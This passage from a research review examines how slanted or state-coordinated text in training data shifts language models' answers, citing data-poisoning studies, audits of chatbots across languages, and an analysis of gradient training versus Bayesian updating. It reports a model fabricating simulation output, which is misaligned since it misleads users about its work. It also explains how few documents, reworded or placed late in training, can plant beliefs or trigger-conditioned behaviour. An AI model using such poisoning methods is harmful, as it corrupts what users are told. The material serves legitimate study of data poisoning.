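The 250 documents outweigh the honest majority as long as fewer than about 417 honest documents discuss the question. An obscure claim therefore escapes dilution only while few others write about it. The same calculation suggests that a source could dominate more easily in a language with little text online, a risk that Graf and colleagues also raise.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) ran the most direct test for contested claims in *Layer of Truth*. They continued training Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on true and false versions of 52 well-established facts, such as which animal runs fastest. When 10% of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5 to 9% of cases. When 50% were false, they did so in 27 to 33% of cases, and at 90 or 100%, in more than 55%. Answers that matched neither version stayed at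 roughly 25 to 35%, so the models mostly switched from the true answer to the false one without becoming less decisive.

Because the total amount of training was fixed, raising the share of false statements also raised their number and left fewer true ones. A rough comparison within the study partly separates the effect of the share from that of the amount. When every statement was false, a visible shift appeared after about 100,000 tokens. A full run was about 1.2 million tokens, so at a 10% share the models had been trained on about 120,000 tokens of false statements by the end, but they rarely preferred the false answer. The true statements in the other 90% of the text seem to have prevented a similar shift. The models had also learned most of these facts in their original training, which would have favoured the truth in both cases.

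Krestnikov's experiments with coherent false rules also suggest that the share matters, since the models usually favoured whichever rule was more common. The worst-case limits on learning from corrupted data depend on the share of corrupted examples too, because the adversary concentrates them on questions where it can match the number of honest examples.

In Churina and colleagues' experiments, the averages rose with the share of false text, but individual answers often flipped suddenly after long periods without change. Different facts flipped at different points, so the average for a whole topic can change smoothly even when each answer changes abruptly. Gu and colleagues similarly expect their thresholds to be less visible in real text, where facts vary in frequency and difficulty.

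### When honest text strengthens the source's answer

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that honest text can also make a conditional behaviour stronger, whereas the explanation so far treats it as either irrelevant or protective. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A student model fine-tuned on 5,000 of them answered ordinary questions in English, even when the user was Michael. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

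The extra training steps don't explain this, because training just as long on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was zero with no teacher lists, peaked at 58.7% when 30% came from the teacher, and returned to zero when all of them did. Neither a larger share nor a larger number consistently made the effect stronger.

Clarke and colleagues explain this effect with a simple regression. In the teacher's lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, so the model can't tell which one predicts German. It mostly attributes German to the task, so no German appears when Michael asks about something else. The other users' lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Unrelated instruction data didn't produce the effect by itself because it doesn't provide this contrast.

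A similar result appeared with visible content. Fine-tuning on 600 outdated bird names given to Michael rarely made a model talk like someone from the nineteenth century. When 20,000 modern bird names given to other users were added, Gemma 3 4B talked that way in 77.3% of its answers to Michael. With only 100 outdated names in the same total number of examples, the rate was 7.7%, so the effect still required a minimum number of outdated names, even with modern names for contrast.

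If this carries over to pretraining, honest reports on a war would make B less likely as the model's default answer, but they would also help the model learn that B goes with the dogmatic outlet's masthead. More honest text could then move a model towards answering B under that masthead and A elsewhere, instead of A everywhere. The experiments used fine-tuning and unusual behaviours, and in one case Gemma learned to answer in German without any contrasting data once it had 100,000 lists. It is unknown whether a corpus of real news produces this effect.

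### The experiments that would settle it

The proposed explanation fits the evidence fairly well if it includes a condition on the model's capacity. A fixed number of slanted documents is enough when little text contradicts them and the pattern is useful enough for the model to store. The trigger experiments support this for cases where the other text is unrelated, and Gu and colleagues' biographies show why the condition on capacity is necessary. Churina and colleagues' results support the claim that the ratio of honest to slanted documents matters once honest documents address the same question.

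None of these studies separately varies the number of documents supporting each claim and the amount of unrelated text. A decisive experiment would pretrain models on a fixed number of documents stating B, while independently varying the number stating A and the amount of unrelated text. If the explanation is right, adding unrelated text should make little difference as long as the model can still learn the claim, while adding documents stating A should switch the model's default answer from B to A at a predictable ratio of A to B documents. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether capacity changes that ratio.

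Such an experiment would also need to ask the question with and without cues to the source, because an average over prompts could hide that a model has learned both answers. Retesting the same models after post-training would show whether it greatly reduces the effect on claims of fact, as Graf and colleagues found for company preferences. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, so the finding that larger models retain less of the effect needs testing at the size of commercial systems.

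## State-controlled media as a real case

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote or chose the slanted text and added it themselves. Governments that control their press have been putting such text on the web for years. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces it from Chinese newspapers to the answers of commercial chatbots. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without the text and compare the two versions, so the paper reports six studies that each cover part of this process.

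### How much state-coordinated text a corpus contains

Waight and colleagues started from two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One has 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to scripts from the central government. The other has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. This material comes close to a dogmatic source on the merits of the leadership, since the newspapers would presumably print the praise whether or not the leaders deserved it. It may well be accurate on other matters, such as when a party congress met.

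The first study compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state-coordinated article. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. By the same test, only 0.13% matched an article from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share that matched state-coordinated articles ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall 1.64%.

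Two human coders checked a sample of pairs. Of those just above the cut-off, one coder judged that 85.6% involved copying, and the other 94.8%. But most matching pages reproduce only parts of an article, and only 12% came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company's and a machine manufacturer's. A model, or a developer filtering the data, would therefore often be unable to identify the source of the text from the web address.

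The match rate measures copied wording, not false claims, and it leaves out what censors removed, which could matter a lot. In the running example, with a dogmatic source at 24%, the top of the range, B appears in 39% of documents, so A is still the more common answer. If a censor deletes just over a third of the honest documents that give A, the two answers tie. A state that promotes B and suppresses A can therefore make B the more common answer with a much smaller share of the text than it would need if it only promoted B.

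### Whether commercial models have trained on it

Companies rarely publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in five GPT and Claude models. The researchers selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated articles and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced something close to the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, and they completed the other phrases at the same rate or a lower one.

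The state phrases were, if anything, harder to guess than the ordinary ones, many of which were boilerplate, such as notices that a website doesn't endorse the articles it reprints. In a sample of CulturaX, 44% of the ordinary openings had only one continuation, compared with about 6% of the state openings.

This is good evidence that the models were trained on such text. It doesn't show how much of it was in their training data, because the researchers chose phrases that recur often. It also doesn't show that the text affected the models' opinions, since a model can complete a slogan without treating it as true in other contexts.

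### Adding scripted news to a model

Only the third study changed what a model learned. Waight and colleagues continued training Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, on three different corpora:

- scripted news
- unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length
- ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, without any that resembled state-coordinated text

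They then trained every version to follow instructions in English and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from the original model, which had received only the instruction training.

After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news (at most 3.3 million tokens), the new model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The two controls, Chinese web pages and unscripted news, also made answers more favourable, but less so. The web pages show the effect of Chinese text in general, so language alone can't explain the additional effect of scripted news. The unscripted news helps rule out differences in subject as the explanation. Censorship shapes what Chinese sites publish, so neither control is free of state influence, and the comparison may understate the state's total effect.

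When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news described a democracy. Not every answer follows this order. When asked whether local elections are fair, the web-page model answered yes without qualification, while the unscripted-news model listed several problems.

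The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in commercial models. All the added text in the main condition was scripted news, and it came late in training, when new text tends to have more influence. The 80% figure measures how often the answer became more favourable, not by how much. Still, the researchers also found the effect in Llama 3.1 8B and when GPT-4o rated each answer separately.

When the researchers translated the instruction training into Chinese, scripted news had a smaller effect. Post-training in English may therefore correct a model's English answers more than its Chinese ones, which would widen the gap between them even with the same pretraining data.

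### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from state-coordinated text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the preregistered fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one to a Chinese prompt and one to an English prompt. They read both answers in the same language, after translation, so that they couldn't tell which prompt had produced which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions.

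With language models as judges and a different set of questions, the figures for China were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Within each family, the stronger model had the larger gap. Some models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which would make sense if Chinese media cover those governments favourably.

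The fifth study repeated the comparison with real people's questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. It used 822 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models were again more favourable in Chinese. An estimated 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat were about politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 46 users wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay, and 29 wanted an answer to a question. The study shows that a slant can reach ordinary users, but it didn't test whether they believe what they read.

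### Whether a national language is friendlier anyway

People may write more kindly about their own country in their own language even when no government tells them to. A model trained on their text would then describe the country more favourably in that language even if the press were free. The sixth study addresses this by comparing 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. The researchers asked questions about each country, its institutions and its leaders in English and in the national language. The national-language answers were more favourable where Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index showed less media freedom.

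The table sets out what several rival explanations predict and what Waight and colleagues found.

| Rival explanation | What it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese text is kinder about every country | Chinese answers also favour the United States and Britain | No clear preference |
| People write kindly about their own country | National-language answers are friendlier in free countries too | About the same as English, or less friendly |
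| English text is hostile to unfree countries | The pattern disappears when another language replaces English | It persists with Spanish, and with Chinese in three of four models |
| Languages of unfree countries produce kinder answers about everyone | Answers about the United States and China show the same pattern | Generally not, apart from some warmth towards China |

These checks make it unlikely that national pride explains the whole pattern, but they don't establish that state media caused it in any particular country. Press freedom tends to correlate with wealth, political culture and the amount of independent writing online, and 37 countries are too few to separate these factors. A popular government with a controlled press might also receive plenty of sincere praise. The strongest evidence of causation is the Llama experiment, which covers only China and doesn't test a commercial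 model.

### Newer models

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, so the team repeated some of the audits on the newest models available when the paper appeared. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. A panel of six models judged the answers, which reduces the risk that one judge's preferences produced the result.

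The team also changed how it handled refusals. In the original study, judges compared refusals with real answers, and the refusals usually lost. The new audit leaves out any question that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions, so its result covers only those it answered in both languages.

*Cross-National Audit* again finds more favourable national-language answers where the press is less free, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourability. Newer models also completed far more of the state phrases, but that increase is hard to interpret because the method changed. *Memorization Evidence* explains that the newer models could write longer continuations and that some needed an extra instruction to continue the text at all.

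### A wrong belief or an answer that depends on language

Most of this evidence suggests a source-dependent limit, with the language of the prompt as the cue. In the mixture formula, a question in Chinese raises the probability of Chinese sources, which contain a larger share of state-coordinated text than English sources do. Language can also be a helpful cue. A parent who asks about childhood vaccinations in Danish probably wants the Danish schedule, and results from Waight and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to give a country's own schedule if few people elsewhere speak its language.

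Training on scripted news also made Llama 2's answers about China more favourable in languages other than simplified Chinese, especially traditional Chinese and Japanese, and somewhat less so in Korean. All three share many tokens with simplified Chinese, traditional Chinese the most and Korean the least. English answers also became more favourable, though by less than the Chinese ones, and answers about other countries changed much less.

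The audits of commercial models can't measure this spill-over because they use English as the baseline. If state media had made the Chinese and English answers equally favourable, the comparison would show no slant. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, gave the more favourable answer in Chinese only 59% of the time. That could look nearly neutral, but its English answers already described China's political system in official terms. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares models with each other in the same language. On that test, DeepSeek V4 Pro had about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the more favourable answer about China. Because its slant is consistent across languages, it is closer to a general belief, though the developer's post-training choices may have caused it.

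Favourability is also a loose measure of belief. An answer can be more flattering without containing a false statement, and none of the six studies tests whether models rely on the favourable view in other tasks. The results are good evidence that language changes models' answers about governments, but weaker evidence that it changes what they would accept as fact.

An audit of answers about the war in Ukraine suggests the difference is often one of degree. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. The score is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, and ranges from −100 to 100.

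| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango | −27.3 |

The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language. Chupilkin matched languages to countries and found that a weaker lean correlated with warmer public opinion of Russia (0.57 across 35 countries) and with less aid to Ukraine (−0.71 between weakness of lean and amount of aid, across 41 donors). The pattern is consistent with national media influencing the models, but Chupilkin didn't trace any of it to training data.

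Some of it may also reflect the model's poor language skills. Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, has very little text online. A model that processes Sango poorly will have trouble telling the two sides apart, which pulls its score towards zero and makes it look relatively pro-Russian. This can't explain the result for Russian, which has an enormous amount of text.

### Where researchers found small or unexpected effects

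Other audits found that language mattered less. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) translated its English questions about rival countries into Russian, French and Chinese, and found only marginal differences in the answers. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), nine models kept the same position in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue when the researchers varied the prompts. These results needn't contradict Waight and colleagues. A model can take the same side in every language and still describe a government more warmly in one of them. Directly comparing two long answers will pick up differences in tone that a choice between fixed positions misses.

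Most answers may show no obvious slant, even where language clearly matters. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports on 21,708 trials with models that process both images and text. Answers followed the Chinese state's framing in 15.98% of trials in Chinese and 5.85% in English. Models refused slightly less often in Chinese, so the difference came from how they answered.

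The language a model is fine-tuned for doesn't predict which side its answers favor either. Text in a country's language isn't the same as text from its government. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four open models that share a base model but were fine-tuned for different language communities. It tested their responses in Ukrainian, Russian and English to ten Russian narratives, including denial of the killings at Bucha. In Russian, the model tuned for Ukrainian users showed the least resistance to these narratives, and the model tuned for Russian users showed the most. The fine-tuning data may have contained little about the war in the language of the question, or fine-tuning may have weakened the effects of the base model's earlier training.

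### Learned in training or found by search

Many chatbots can also search the web while answering, so they can repeat propaganda they never learned in training. This makes the best-known case of suspected deliberate influence, the Pravda network, harder to interpret. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network's roughly 150 sites produce no original reporting and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an open model for European languages, cites an estimate that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. It also cites an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

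Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. They tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute these references mainly to data voids, which are topics on which a search finds few reliable pages. Thirteen prompts are too few to establish how common the problem is, and the rate in any such audit depends heavily on which claims the researchers choose. Questions about obscure false stories will run into data voids more often than questions about famous events.

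Propagandists can fill a data void on purpose, and an analysis in Lawfare argues that data voids and deliberate seeding both occur. It describes false stories that spread through so many fringe sites that they reach search results, as well as direct attempts to corrupt AI systems.

Neither the NewsGuard figure nor the one from Alyukov and colleagues measures what the models learned in training. A link to a Pravda site suggests that the chatbot found the page through search, but an answer without a link could come from search or training. Asking the same questions with search switched off would help to separate the two, as would a phrase-completion test like the one Waight and colleagues used for Chinese state media. The difference matters because a company can block a site from its search results in a day, but doing so won't remove a claim the model has already learned.

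TildeOpen's developers tried to keep their model from learning state propaganda by removing sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic. The topic filter may matter more, because if Russian propaganda spreads the way Chinese state-coordinated text does, most copies will be on sites that aren't on any blacklist of known outlets.

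## Where gradient training departs from Bayesian updating

Many of the Chinese newspapers in the training corpora printed the same government scripts. A reader who knew this would count each script once, but training on the newspapers updates the model again for every copy. This is one of several ways gradient training differs from Bayes' rule.

Models update in two ways that should be considered separately. During training, each gradient step changes the model's weights, the numbers it keeps afterwards. During use, the weights stay fixed, but the model's answers change as the prompt grows, and that change disappears when the conversation ends. Researchers have described both processes as Bayesian, for different reasons.

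### Training as approximate Bayesian sampling

The standard training algorithm is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of data. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) studied SGD with a constant learning rate, which sets the step size. The weights move towards a low point of the loss and then fluctuate around it, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. These fluctuating weights follow a normal distribution under four assumptions: the batch noise is normal, its strength is the same throughout the region, the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and the loss has the shape of a quadratic bowl. A Bayesian posterior is often roughly normal near its peak too, so with suitable settings the weights resemble draws from the posterior.

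For a single weight, their result gives the bouncing a variance of

εb² / (2Sa),

where ε is the learning rate, b² the variance of the gradient from one example, S the batch size and a the curvature of the bowl. With N examples and a flat prior, the posterior variance is about 1/(Na). The two are equal only if ε = 2S/(Nb²). A Bayesian's uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, whereas the bouncing shrinks only if the developer lowers the learning rate or enlarges the batches. Mandt and colleagues also note that the assumptions often fail early in a run, before the weights get near a low point. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) adds that an exact match with a standard sampling method would require noise of equal strength in every direction.

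In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared networks by what they compute rather than by their weights. They trained a network at least 10,000 times from random starting points, on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, and counted how often each pattern of answers to a set of test questions appeared. They then estimated how often each pattern would appear among networks with random weights that happened to fit the training data. This estimate is a Bayesian posterior probability, with the untrained network as the prior. The two figures agreed closely, although the posterior probabilities of different patterns varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Both were much higher for simple patterns, so the preference for simplicity seems to come mainly from the network's design and much less from SGD.

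This is good evidence for a Bayesian interpretation of training, but it doesn't cover sources that disagree. The posterior in the comparison assumes that every training label is correct and that the network fits all of them. If one document continues a context with A and another continues the same context with B, no function fits both.

### The prompt as evidence

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. In 2022, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues explained it as implicit Bayesian inference. In their account, the model infers a hidden concept that would account for the examples, then predicts what would come next under that concept. An ideal next-token predictor does the same when it infers which source produced the text, with the source as the hidden concept.

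*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested this account with the martingale property, which informally means that a Bayesian can't expect its belief to move in a particular direction. Suppose a learner gives A a probability of 80% and is about to read an honest document that is right 80% of the time. There is a 68% chance that the document will favour A, raising the learner's belief to 94%, and a 32% chance that it will favour B, lowering the belief to 50%. The average is 0.68 × 94% + 0.32 × 50% = 80%, the same as the starting belief.

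For a language model, the test uses data that the model generates itself. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. The model could predict the next patient's result immediately, or invent results for several other patients first. The invented results add no information, so the prediction should be the same on average. Any Bayesian learner has this property when the order of the data is irrelevant, as it is here.

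They ran three experiments on models including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Some of the experiments also used GPT-4. The table gives the main results.

| Data in the prompt | What the model generated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coin flips, with heads 30%, 50% or 70% likely | 25 more flips | Mostly consistent with the property, except GPT-4 |
| The same | 100 more flips | More frequent violations |
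| 100 numbers from a normal distribution | 50 more numbers | Clear violations in every model except GPT-3.5 |
| 80 patients, each with or without a symptom and a disease | 40 more patients | Violations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

As the prompt grew, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became confident more slowly than a Bayesian learner would, although GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few coin flips. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian learner.

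The failures on long sequences are only a weak sign of how a model treats real evidence, because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of erring at each step has a 22% chance of erring at least once within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short sequences, where the violations they found are harder to dismiss. However, their data were deliberately simple, and the models they tested are now old.

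### Replies and newer models

The strongest defence of the Bayesian reading is that these violations exist but worsen predictions only slightly. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measured the extra log loss of two Qwen2.5 models compared with an ideal Bayesian predictor. After 256 binary outcomes, the extra loss was only 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter model. They blended the predictions with a 1% uniform guess to avoid extreme penalties. With few examples, the models were clearly closer to the Bayesian predictor than to one that just copies the observed frequencies.

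Departing from Bayesian prediction can increase the loss more on ordinary text. When the prompt contained between 3 and 60 pieces of evidence for a factual question, averaging Qwen's predictions over different orders of the evidence lowered the loss by the same amount as raising the probability of each correct token by 11%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was about a tenth as large. Some models therefore seem to make nearly Bayesian predictions on some tasks, although good predictions of what documents say don't establish which answer is true.

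Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, repeated the martingale test on multiple-choice questions by having Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B answer the same question many times within one response. The probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, but settling didn't make the answers more accurate. On a common-sense test, Llama scored 50% with this method and 78% when asked normally. Putting five ordinary answers at the start of the prompt restored its score to 78%.

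Reasoning can also push a belief in a predictable direction. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to rate how strongly each reasoning step supported a claim. It tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, with three prompts on three kinds of question. In 51 of the 54 combinations that used step-by-step reasoning, higher starting beliefs predicted larger increases. On contested opinions from a Reddit forum, the slope was about 0.1 on average, so a model that started at 80% would move about three points further upward per step than one that started at 50%. The models received no new documents while reasoning, so the results show that reasoning can entrench beliefs but not how models respond to evidence.

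Newer models do much better when the prompt contains everything they need for the calculation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented protein classes, gave models the exact probability of each laboratory result, and asked for updated beliefs after every result. Without reasoning, all five models they tested deviated far from Bayes' rule after a few results. With reasoning, newer ones such as Gemma 4 31B followed it almost exactly. When the problem had no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated the output of a simulation, but once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the right answer. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also found that updates within a prompt fit Bayes' rule better in larger and more capable models.

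A model that can reason correctly about a slanted source in a prompt doesn't do so before each gradient step in pretraining, so this ability doesn't change what happens to the weights.

### Hypotheses, priors and sources

A Bayesian learner starts with explicit hypotheses and a prior probability for each, while a network starts with a tendency towards simple functions. For a Bayesian, the one obstacle that no evidence can overcome is a prior of zero on the truth. This doesn't arise for a network, because its output gives every token some probability, so the true answer never starts at exactly zero. But the network's preference for simplicity favours a dogmatic source's consistent errors over careless writers' scattered ones. It doesn't favour those consistent errors over the truth, which is often simple too.

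The Bayesian learner that succeeded in the running example also had a model of how sources produce statements, and used it to discount the source that always pushed B. Log loss does not reward a network for doing the same. Of the departures from Bayesian updating, this one probably helps such a source most, because it removes the Bayesian's main defence.

Models do weigh sources within a prompt, though not always sensibly. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that attributing evidence to a source changed how much weight a model gave it, even when nothing confirmed the attribution. Models also adopted a source's error more often if it matched a wrong answer they already found plausible. A model that has learned B in training might therefore accept B more readily when a prompt repeats it.

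### One article copied 100 times

Suppose 100 honest writers answer the question independently, 80 with A and 20 with B. Other websites then reprint one of the B articles until it appears 100 times, so the corpus contains 80 documents for A and 119 for B. If the websites would have reprinted the article whether or not it was right, the 99 reprints have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the probability assigned to either answer.

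| Learner | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Bayesian that recognises the reprints | A, at odds of about 10^36 to 1 |
| Bayesian that treats the reprints as independent | B, at odds of about 3 × 10^23 to 1 |
| Ideal next-token predictor | 60% B |
| Ideal next-token predictor after the developer removes the reprints | 20% B |

A model with only one adjustable number, the log odds of B, shows why the predictor ends up between the two Bayesians. Under Bayes' rule, each independent report for B adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to this number. A gradient step for a B-document adds the learning rate multiplied by the model's current probability for A. As the model comes to expect B, each copy therefore raises the log odds by less, while each A-document lowers them by more. These changes balance when the model's probability for B equals B's frequency, 60%. Copying makes B the most likely answer without producing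 the extreme certainty of the naive Bayesian.

Real networks also respond differently to copies and rewordings. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented subjects into the continued pretraining of an early Olmo model. Each passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time. The exact copies raised the probability of the facts more at first, but the model forgot them faster, and by step 2,000 the gains were similar. A propaganda outlet that rewords its claims may therefore gain as much lasting influence as one that reprints them, and rewording makes the repetition harder for a developer to filter out.

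Repetition can also make a model worse overall. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted 10% of the training tokens to repeated documents and varied how often each one appeared. For a model with 344 million parameters, the damage peaked at around 100 to 155 repeats, where the model did only as well as one trained without repeats using two thirds of the computing power. Repeating a larger set fewer times, or a tiny set many more times, did less harm. One copied article would take up far less than 10% of a real corpus, so it would mainly affect the question it discusses.

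Counting every source once isn't always right either. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models three reports from each of two sources, where any single report was right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three reports if their errors are independent, but only one if they are exact copies. When the correctness of the reports had a correlation of 0.3, three that agreed were worth 1.7 independent reports.

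The prompt gave the models all of these facts. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without help, and an instruction to count each source once made them less accurate because it led them to discard evidence. The same instruction helped the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were copies, which means Haiku had not been discounting the copies properly. A developer who kept only one article per outlet would similarly lose evidence from newspapers with several independent reporters.

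### The order of the evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent reports doesn't matter, because multiplying their likelihood ratios gives the same product in any order. In gradient training, order can change the result. Suppose the one-number model starts at 50% with a learning rate of 0.1 and reads 50 documents for A and 50 for B. If all the B-documents come last, it ends at 73% for B. If they come first, it ends at 27% for B. Shuffling the documents usually keeps it much closer to 50%.

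Chang and colleagues saw this kind of recency in Olmo. The probability the model gave a new fact rose soon after each exposure and then fell at a slowing rate, with about as much lost between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. They infer that if a fact comes up too rarely, the model forgets it between exposures and never learns it, however long training lasts. Forgetting is thus another reason repetitive sources have an advantage.

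Forgetting slowed late in pretraining because the developers had lowered the learning rate. With a constant rate, the difference disappeared. The model gained about as much from each exposure to a fact late in pretraining as early on. There is therefore little sign that models are especially receptive to individual facts early in pretraining, although the first exposure to a fact had the largest effect. Learned trust may be different, since earlier training changed how much Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models absorbed from new text.

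Because of this recency effect, a dogmatic source influences the model more when its documents arrive late in training than when they arrive early. Shuffling the pretraining data removes most of this advantage, but the advantage returns if the source makes up much of a later training run, such as one that adds recent news.

### One set of weights

After reading its data, a Bayesian learner keeps a whole posterior, which records both its best estimate and how much evidence supports it. Ordinary training leaves a single set of weights. Suppose one corpus has 10 documents on a question and another has 10,000, each split evenly between A and B. Both lead to a 50% prediction for B. If a Bayesian learner initially considered every frequency of B equally likely, ten further documents for B would raise its prediction to 73% after the small corpus but barely change it after the large one. The one-number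 model's prediction rises to 61% in both cases, because its single number is the same after either corpus.

A large network has room to record more than this, and a low learning rate reduces how much each document changes it. But unless training gives it some equivalent of a count of the evidence it has already seen, ten documents late in training can shift it more than they should, whether they come from a dogmatic source or are honest corrections.

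A model can express inconsistent beliefs in different conversations even though its weights are the same. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film's rating passing different thresholds. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every model and rule they tested. When they asked all the questions in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, which suggests that the models could apply the rules when they saw their earlier answers.

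### From a belief to its implications

When a Bayesian changes one belief, the probability of everything that depends on it changes immediately. Networks often fail to make even the simplest of these updates. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described one such failure, which they named the reversal curse, in which a model trained on sentences of the form "X is Y" may not learn that Y is X. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Models could reverse a sentence when it was in the prompt, so the failure lies in what training stores, not in an inability to draw the inference.

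Training does spread some beliefs further, as it did with the false baking temperature in Slocum and colleagues' study. Chang and colleagues found that a few exposures to a text raised the probability of its exact sentences most, paraphrases less, and conclusions that combined several sentences least. Churina and colleagues found that false beliefs carried over only imperfectly between languages.

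Training a model on a claim does not fully update its beliefs about what the claim implies. This limits a dogmatic source's influence, because a model may repeat the source's false claim that one army fired first and still describe the rest of the war accurately. It also makes the false claim harder to correct, since the model may never connect it with facts elsewhere in the corpus that contradict it. A source can overcome much of the limit on its influence by stating the claim's implications itself.

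### Which Bayesian conclusions carry over

The identification results apply fully to gradient-trained networks. A network may still answer confidently when the data fit both answers, but that confidence comes from its bias toward simple functions, the frequencies in its corpus or its post-training.

Berk's theorem, which describes where a misspecified Bayesian's beliefs converge, applies to gradient training in modified form. Log loss uses the same measure of closeness to the data, but a network can represent the mixture of A and B, whereas the naive Bayesian had to choose between them. Near the 37.5% threshold, the network should therefore be undecided instead of certain.

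Several other Bayesian conclusions don't hold for networks trained by gradient descent. Documents that carry no evidence change a network's answers, whereas a Bayesian who knew the source would ignore them. When documents supporting the truth outnumber the others by a larger margin, the network doesn't move closer to certainty if their proportion stays the same. Shared data don't guarantee agreement either, because two networks that read the same documents in a different order can finish with different answers.

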